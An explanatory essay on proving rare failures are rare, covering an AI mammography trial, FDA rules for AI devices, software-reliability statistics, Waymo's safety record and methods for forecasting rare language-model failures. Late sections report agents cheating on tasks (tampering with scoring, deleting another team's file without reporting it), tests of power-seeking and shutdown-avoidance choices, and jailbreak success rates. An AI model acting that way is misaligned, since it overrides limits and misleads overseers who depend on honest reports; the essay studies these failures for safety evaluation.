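A Swedish trial of breast screening used existing practice as its standard. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with the software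 marking suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The screening missed some of these cancers. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so they would accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above the usual one.

There were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 1.55 with AI support, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. With a margin of 15%, or a limit of 1.15, the same data would have failed. The best estimate was that AI support reduced interval cancers, but even with more than 100,000 women, the trial could not rule out an increase of 18%.

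Other results were more clearly favourable. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The software also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no decline in detection.

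Regulators who compare a new device with existing practice don't have to choose an acceptable number of missed cancers. The standard also tightens as practice improves. If AI-supported reading becomes the normal method, the next system will have to match a sensitivity of about 80% instead of 74%. But if the comparison allows a margin, small declines can accumulate. If five systems in a row each had a failure rate 20% higher than the one before, the last would have about 2.5 times the original failure rate. An AI developer that checks only whether each model is about as safe as its predecessor runs the same risk, unless it also compares new models with a fixed starting point.

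### Who bears the risk and who benefits

Benefit can justify risk in medicine partly because the two usually fall on the same people. The U.S. Code directs the FDA to judge a device's safety for the people meant to use it, weighing the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. A patient who takes the IDx-DR test might be falsely reassured, but the test might also save that patient's sight.

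In mammography, the people harmed and the people helped overlap less, because the woman whose cancer the screening misses is not the woman whose cancer it finds. But neither knows beforehand which she will be, so both have reason to prefer the method with the better odds. The saving in radiologists' time, however, goes first to the health service. If interval cancers had risen by 15%, women would have borne the harm and received much of the benefit only indirectly, through shorter queues or lower costs.

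With general-purpose AI, the people at risk may get very little of the benefit. A software company gains from a model that writes good code. If an attacker uses the same model to shut down a hospital's network, the patients suffer from a risk they never agreed to, while the benefit went largely to others. Total benefits might still exceed total harms, but that would not justify the harm to the patients.

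The objection is therefore strongest for harms to a model's own users, such as a bug in a program they asked it to write. It is much weaker for attacks on third parties. In those cases, developers should at least show that the people exposed benefit overall, and it is doubtful that a developer should be the one to decide. Developers can sometimes show such a benefit. A model that finds security flaws might protect the hospital more than it endangers it, provided that defenders get to use it first.

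### AI devices that change after approval

The FDA's system assumes that a device stays largely the same after review, but AI manufacturers expect to keep updating theirs. An update can improve performance on one measure but not another. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% with the old version. It found no improvement for interval cancers, which most concerned the trial's designers, with 44.5% getting the highest score from the new version and 45.0% from the old.

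Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to get some device changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and validated, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes generally still need one.

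Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. The plans are better suited to changes a manufacturer can describe in advance, such as retraining a detector on images from a new camera. The developer of a general-purpose model often learns what a new version can do only after training it, so a plan would have to state which newly discovered abilities end the advance approval.

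The rest of US policy is unsettled. In January 2025, the FDA drafted broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made finishing that guidance a priority for the coming year, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised for sale. The FDA describes its August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

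In its August paper, the FDA acknowledges that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by checks in clinical conditions. The agency would evaluate the finished product, not the underlying model alone. Covington reported that the agency has also asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates they did not make, since many will build on another company's model.

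The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz pointed out that the agency's guidance already allows something similar but that, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do it. This trade is reasonable for a device whose errors are fairly common and individually limited, because monitoring will reveal a high error rate before many patients are harmed. It is a poor choice when a single failure could be catastrophic, because monitoring might not provide clear evidence of the problem until that failure happens.

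## How much testing it takes to show that a failure is rare

When a single failure could be catastrophic, developers need evidence that failures are rare before they release the system. The obvious way to get it is to test the system many times and see whether it fails. The lower the acceptable failure rate, the more tests this takes, and very low rates require a very large number.

### The rule of three

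Suppose evaluators want to show that a model fails in fewer than 1% of trials. They run n trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, and the chance of n good trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance has to be small when p is as high as the limit, or a bad model could easily pass by luck. By convention "small" usually means 5%, which statisticians describe as 95% confidence:

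(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

n ≈ 3 / p

This is called the rule of three. If the evaluators decide beforehand to allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side, which raises n to about 4.7 / p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure allowed |
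|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Deciding beforehand matters because extending a test after a failure gives the model a second way to pass. Suppose the evaluators run 2,995 trials and, only after seeing one failure, extend the test to 4,742 in the hope of seeing no more. A model exactly at the 0.1% limit can then pass with either no failures in 2,995 trials or one in 4,742, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

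Industrial standards use the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. For software that must act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the strictest level calls for 300,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, or 460,000 at 99%.

The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. If evaluators write 300 questions and reword each one ten times, the 3,000 prompts may provide little more evidence than the original 300, because a model that handles one wording safely will often handle the others safely too. Finding no failures on ordinary prompts is also weak evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

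Evaluators also have to detect the failures. If a grader catches only half of them, the evaluators need twice as many trials, because failures show up at half their true rate. False alarms add work too, since a grader that wrongly flags one output in 10,000 will flag about 300 in a test of 3 million, and people will have to check them all.

### Good systems often fail strict tests

A test that allows no failures keeps out bad systems, but it also rejects many good ones. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and a model's true failure rate is half that, 0.05%. Its chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%, so it will fail the test nearly four times in five despite comfortably meeting the standard. Even a model with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about a quarter of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

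The power of a test is the chance that a good system passes it. Evaluators can increase it by running more trials and allowing more failures. With 4,742 trials and one failure allowed, the model whose failure rate is half the limit passes 31% of the time. Raising that to about 82% would take roughly 19,400 trials, more than six times as many as in the original test, with up to 12 failures allowed.

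When a test has low power, a developer that believes its model failed through bad luck will also be tempted to run the test again. Sometimes the developer will be right, but a model exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Evaluators therefore need to know how many times a developer ran a test before they can interpret a pass. The advance agreement and sealed results of the IDx-DR trial guarded against this kind of retesting.

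### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied this kind of reasoning to the programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Their main example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That averages one in ten billion per hour, which is ten times stricter than the limit of one in a billion per hour for aircraft systems.

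A system that just meets this requirement fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Someone testing a single copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With ten copies running at once the wait is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

Even then, one failure is poor evidence. They considered a test designed to reject only 5% of systems that meet the requirement. If the test ends at the first failure, it has a more than 50% chance of accepting a system that fails ten times as often as the requirement allows. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but the test takes three times as long, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

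AI developers are better placed than aircraft makers in one respect, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and test it much faster than people use it. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day in real use, and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from more than a million years to about 16 months. They thought faster testing was little use for flight control, where a computer handles ten or more inputs a second.

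Testing only the dangerous conversations could be very useful for a language model. If only one conversation in 100,000 offers an opportunity for serious harm, evaluators can skip the other 99,999. But they have to know what the dangerous conversations look like, and they may not if the model has new abilities. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

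### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the test

Engineers usually fix bugs as they find them during testing, so the program fails less and less often. A reliability growth model is a formula fitted to this improvement, which engineers can use to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. In principle, they could then avoid testing the final version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure rate by a factor of about four. At ten inputs a second, a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions means the program can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a million billion. The curve predicted that reaching this rate would take 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would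 take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that a curve fitted to the first few bugs still holds at failure rates many orders of magnitude lower, which nobody can check.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain these diminishing returns in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In their example, a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000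 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this possibility matters a great deal in a safety-critical program, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make things. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. Similarly, when an AI developer trains a model to resist a newly found jailbreak, the training may work, but the developer needs fresh tests to learn whether the model resists other jailbreaks or has picked up a new weakness.

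### Why backup versions do not settle it either

If one program cannot be reliable enough, engineers can have separate teams write three versions and use the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 in a million million. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. The approach is attractive because testers only have to confirm the one-in-a-million rate for each version, which is feasible.

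The calculation doesn't work without the assumption that versions fail independently. If engineers know only that each version fails once in a million runs, the chance of a system failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To narrow that range, they need to know how often versions fail on the same input. That rate enters the formula directly, so it has to be about as small as the failure rate they want to prove, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

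Indirect evidence can mislead badly here. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known experiment on this question in 1986, when they tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, others are more likely to fail on it too. Backup versions still help, but far less than they would if failures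 were independent. Daniels and Tudor cite a later calculation from the same data, in which voting among three versions cut failures five- to ninefold.

### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe after watching a program run for n hours without a failure. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. To represent an observer with no idea of the rate, they treated every rate as equally plausible at the start. After n clean hours, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λn), so high rates have become very unlikely. Averaging the chance of further survival over all the rates gives

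P(no failure in the next t hours) = n / (n + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has roughly even odds of running for that long again. After 1,000 hours, for example, it has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without failing, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000.

This result agrees with the rule of three, though it sounds much more pessimistic. With the same starting belief, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/n. A program with a rate of 3/n would have a 5% chance of running another n hours without failing, while one with a far lower rate would almost certainly do so. Averaged over all the possible rates, the chance is one half.

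Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, since most observers know something about how engineers built the program. They ask what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program had a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In their example, the observer must already believe the chance is 46%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

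A good record on earlier projects could in principle justify a strong prior belief, but ten successes out of ten are not enough. If we start with no opinion about a company's methods, that record still leaves a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, that they fail next time. Mathematical proof can help more, but people make mistakes in proofs, and a proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good process with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but that the gain is not dramatic and is far too small for the strictest requirements.

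Daniels and Tudor think this is too pessimistic. They found that in nearly 30 years, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software built to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. The 737 MAX crashes are not exceptions, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. This record is good evidence that the standard's methods work. But it comes from a great deal of use, which Littlewood and Strigini said would eventually settle the matter, and it arrived after millions of people had flown on the aircraft. The methods it supports are also for writing conventional software from explicit requirements, so AI developers cannot simply adopt them.

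Daniels and Tudor also have a more basic objection, which is that the calculations assume the same chance of failure on every run, and many programs don't behave that way. A program that mishandles 29 February could run perfectly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then fail on 29 February 2020. Some faults also take time to build up, so running a million copies for one hour each can't replace running one copy for a long time. An evaluator who tests an AI agent on thousands of ten-minute tasks should not assume that the same failure rate applies to a week-long task.

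### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a complex AI system that has built up its safety record through use. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, how far such cars would have to travel to prove themselves against human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. With 95% confidence throughout, the distances are:

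| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The actual rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

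The first row uses the rule of three: 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving alone to prove before release that their cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

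The driverless taxi company Waymo has since covered about that first distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was already driving more than 4 million miles a week in March, so the total almost certainly passed 275 million during the summer.

The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 161 million miles to detect an improvement of only 20%. Waymo has driven farther than that and found a much larger difference. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. A count of three is uncertain, but even if the long-run average were nearly nine, the reduction would be about 85%.

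However, Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not establish that the cars drove 271 million miles without a fatal crash. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths as much as they reduce serious crashes, they would have about an 86% chance of completing the 275-million-mile test without a death. If they only halve the death rate, the chance is 22%, the same as for the model at half the limit.

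The comparison also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. It excludes motorways, and the cities have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that such studies are difficult because companies have to report their crashes to the US government but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. A law that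 required AI developers to report incidents but not usage would leave the same gap, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many times a failure could have occurred.

Before releasing a new version of its system, Waymo decides whether it is ready using a safety case that draws on several kinds of tests. It uses this crash record afterward to check whether its process was sound.

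### Widening use in steps

Kalra and Paddock suggested that pilot studies might be an essential step between testing and widespread use. A company starts with a few cars in one city and expands if the record is good. The formula for a clean record can help it decide how large each step should be. After n failure-free miles, the chance of at least one failure in the next t miles is t / (n + t). That chance is one half if the company doubles its total mileage, and about 9% if it adds a tenth.

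Small steps limit the harm a failure does, but they don't make failure less likely in the long run. With the same pessimistic prior belief, the chance of reaching ten times the original mileage without a failure is one in ten, whether the company gets there in one step or in 24. With small steps, fewer cars are on the road when the first failure happens, and the company can withdraw or repair them before the same fault harms many more people.

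Like monitoring medical devices after sale, this approach suits only failures that each do limited harm. A fatal crash kills a few people, and driverless miles often replace human miles that carry their own risk. If an AI model could help someone cause a pandemic, its developer can still widen access in steps to learn about more ordinary faults. But a clean record at each step would be little evidence about a catastrophe that the developer expects less than once in a century.

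The failures also have to be visible. Damaged cars are hard to overlook, but a user who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet, so a lack of recorded failures may only mean that nobody reported them.

Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to a program restarts the count, unless its developer can justify keeping the old data. Applied strictly, this rule would make Waymo's total nearly meaningless, because the miles come from many software releases and the company approves each one separately. That seems too strict, because if a series of versions has performed well and the changes between them were small, the old miles are some evidence about the next version.

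According to Littlewood and Strigini, such evidence carries over only if engineers change one part at a time, understand how the parts interact, and leave each version in service long enough to build up a record. Even then, large programs can reach a point where a fix is as likely to do harm as good. A newly trained AI model meets few of these conditions. Training can change all of its behaviour at once, and developers may replace it within months. If the new model is more capable, it can also fail in ways that its predecessor could not, so the old record is least informative about the failures that a tighter pass mark is supposed to prevent.

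### What a tighter pass mark costs

Each tenfold cut in the acceptable failure rate requires ten times as many trials. Suppose a trial is an hour-long task for an AI agent and costs $10, with 1,000 copies running at once. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% then takes about three hours and $30,000. A limit of 0.01% takes 30 hours and $300,000, which a large developer can easily afford. A limit of one in a million takes about four months and $30 million, and by then the developer may have a newer model. Testing also gets slower and more expensive as models become more capable, because they can take on longer tasks, and evaluators have to run longer trials to see how they behave on them.

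The proportional rule therefore remains testable for a while. The steeper Dutch rule becomes impractical to test much sooner, because it lowers the acceptable failure rate from 1% to one in a million when deaths per incident rise a hundredfold. Beyond that point, unless developers can extrapolate from smaller tests, as researchers have tried to do for language models, the remaining evidence of safety has to come from the system's design, its safeguards or limits on its use.

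Limits on use are the easiest to account for. If there are a tenth as many risky occasions, the failure rate can be ten times higher for the same expected harm, and confirming that rate takes a tenth as many trials. A developer that gives a model only to vetted users, or runs it without internet access, may therefore be able to run enough trials to show that it meets a risk limit.

Layered safeguards seem to need even less testing, but much of that reduction depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests, and a filter misses 1% of dangerous answers. If these failures are independent, 0.01% of dangerous requests get an answer past both layers. Confirming the 1% rate for each layer separately takes about 600 trials in total, compared with 29,956 to confirm the 0.01% rate by testing both together. But if the disguises that fool the model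 also tend to fool the filter, the filter may miss 10% of the dangerous answers the model actually gives, making the combined rate ten times higher.

Evaluators can test the filter on dangerous answers produced on purpose, for example by a version of the model that has no training to refuse. This amounts to assuming that the first layer has already failed, as medical software makers must do under IEC 62304. It is a better method than testing the filter on the model's real failures, which would save no trials, because a model that fails 1% of the time needs about 30,000 trials to produce 299 failures. The artificial failures may not resemble real ones, but evaluators can investigate that with far fewer than 30,000 trials.

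Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that no program in them has to be extremely reliable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, drafted in 1991, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good their evidence. Any further safety a plant needed had to come from separate protection. AI regulators could set a similar cap. If the limit for a harm were one in a million, a developer might be allowed to claim a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 from testing the model, and have to show that safeguards separate from the model provide the remaining factor of 100.

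## Estimating rare failures in language models

On public tests, AI agents still fail far more often than once in 10,000 tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

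The tracker gives the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
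| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An aircraft system is allowed to cause a minor problem about once in 1,000 flight hours and a catastrophe about once in a billion. If we treat one run as an hour of operation, the best agent's cheating rate is eight times the limit for minor problems and 8 million times the limit for catastrophes. The comparison is harsh because most of the cheating would do little damage. But it gives an idea of how much agents would have to improve before anyone could trust them, without other safeguards, in a job where one failure could kill people.

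Evaluators can measure a failure rate of 0.8% by counting failures, but by the rule of three, confirming a rate as low as one in a million this way takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from much smaller tests.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only one answer per prompt, so it does not measure this probability. Two models can both pass a test of 1,000 prompts even if the worst prompt has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a failure in one model and a 1 in a billion chance in the other.

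The method starts by measuring the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a particular sentence, evaluators can calculate this probability without waiting for the model to write it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

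Next they take the ten highest probabilities. In a test of 1,000 prompts, these cover roughly the range from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1%. To predict what lies beyond that range, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values such as record floods. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and the scores follow a common pattern called a Gumbel tail, then at high scores

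ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. This is a straight line, so they fit it to the ten points and extend it. The worst of n prompts should sit about where S(ψ) equals 1/n, which gives

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast. In practice, whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

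| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 2,400 |

Testing this model once on each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly reveal no failures, but the forecast would still show that the danger grows quickly with use.

Jones and colleagues forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt. Because small probabilities add up over many prompts, they also forecast the chance of at least one failure. They forecast the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, as well.

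### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each, all designed to extract instructions. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with what happened on 10,000 or more. The rival method in this table fits a standard curve, the log-normal, to all the prompts in the test and not just the worst ten:

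| Forecast | Average error, ten worst prompts | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | About 50-fold | About 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a danger level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | About 20-fold | About 300-fold |

In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, although the row's figure looks poor. If that figure and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points. Larger tests helped. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

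The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

These results mostly concern the chance that a model produces one particular sentence, but a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. So Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a key term. These forecasts were better, with an average error of about 1.5-fold for the worst prompt. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

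In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 job descriptions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when the small test found no prompt with more than a 50% chance of a bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that choosing from a list may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

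Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability growth models also applies here, because the forecast assumes that a curve fitted to a few points continues far beyond them. Jones and colleagues did check their forecasts over a range of up to a thousandfold. But a popular model answers billions of queries a day, so a developer would have to extend the curve much further, from ten points that depend on which prompts happened to be in the test. A developer using such a forecast to meet a pass mark should therefore leave a margin. Even a tenfold margin would not give 95% confidence, because 14% of forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten in one of the better settings.

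### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Repeated sampling gives a more direct measure of danger than the chance of one sentence, but it's expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much it can reveal. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, to five fairly small models whose weights are public. They compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 random ones:

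| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the judge, another language model that classified answers as harmful or safe. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the tested model never failed. Olmo's result suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than this, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, when failures are very rare, the judge's mistakes may affect the measured failure rate as much as the model's failures do.

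To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They create an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, by adjusting its internal activations as it writes. They sample from the copy, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here k is the number of samples, and the sum runs over the harmful ones. P(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the same probability for the copy. Suppose 500 samples from the copy include 50 harmful answers, each a thousand times less likely from the original. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original would have only about a 5% chance of including any failures.

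The copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. If it rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original produces most often, most estimates will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the copy with the original or by switching from the copy to the original after the first few words. They then search for the combination whose estimates vary least.

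On the harmful requests, 1,000 samples from the copy generally matched 10,000 from the original. For two milder faults, flattering the user and making things up, the method needed about 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling. The researchers could check this only for fairly common failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to measure rates far below 1 in 10,000 well. They estimated one rate at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by sampling.

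They also tried to predict how models would respond to prompts they had not tested. Another model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, making 7,725 prompts. The researchers measured the danger of 30% of them and used the results to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of measured prompts with a danger of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

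1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions closely matched the results, but the test was fairly easy. The split was random, so almost every request probably had wordings in both groups, and predicting the response to a new wording of a familiar request is much easier than predicting the response to a request on an unfamiliar subject. The second group was also only a little over twice the size of the first.

The method also needs access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on most leading models without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend the mathematics to reasoning models and longer conversations but have not tried it. They also cite work from the same year by Dorman and colleagues, who use a different sampling technique to find rare outputs. Dorman and colleagues'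 experiments mainly measured the readability of children's stories, a very different task from certifying that a model is safe.

None of these methods guarantees a low failure rate the way a long test without failures does. They are best for finding problems early. A high forecast is a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is reassuring only if the assumptions hold and real use closely resembles the test.

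### Attackers reuse what works

An average failure rate gives the chance of failure on a single request, but an attacker can keep trying until an attack works and then reuse it. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 0.3% of attack attempts on the most resistant model succeeded, compared with 11.4% on the least resistant. At 0.3%, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

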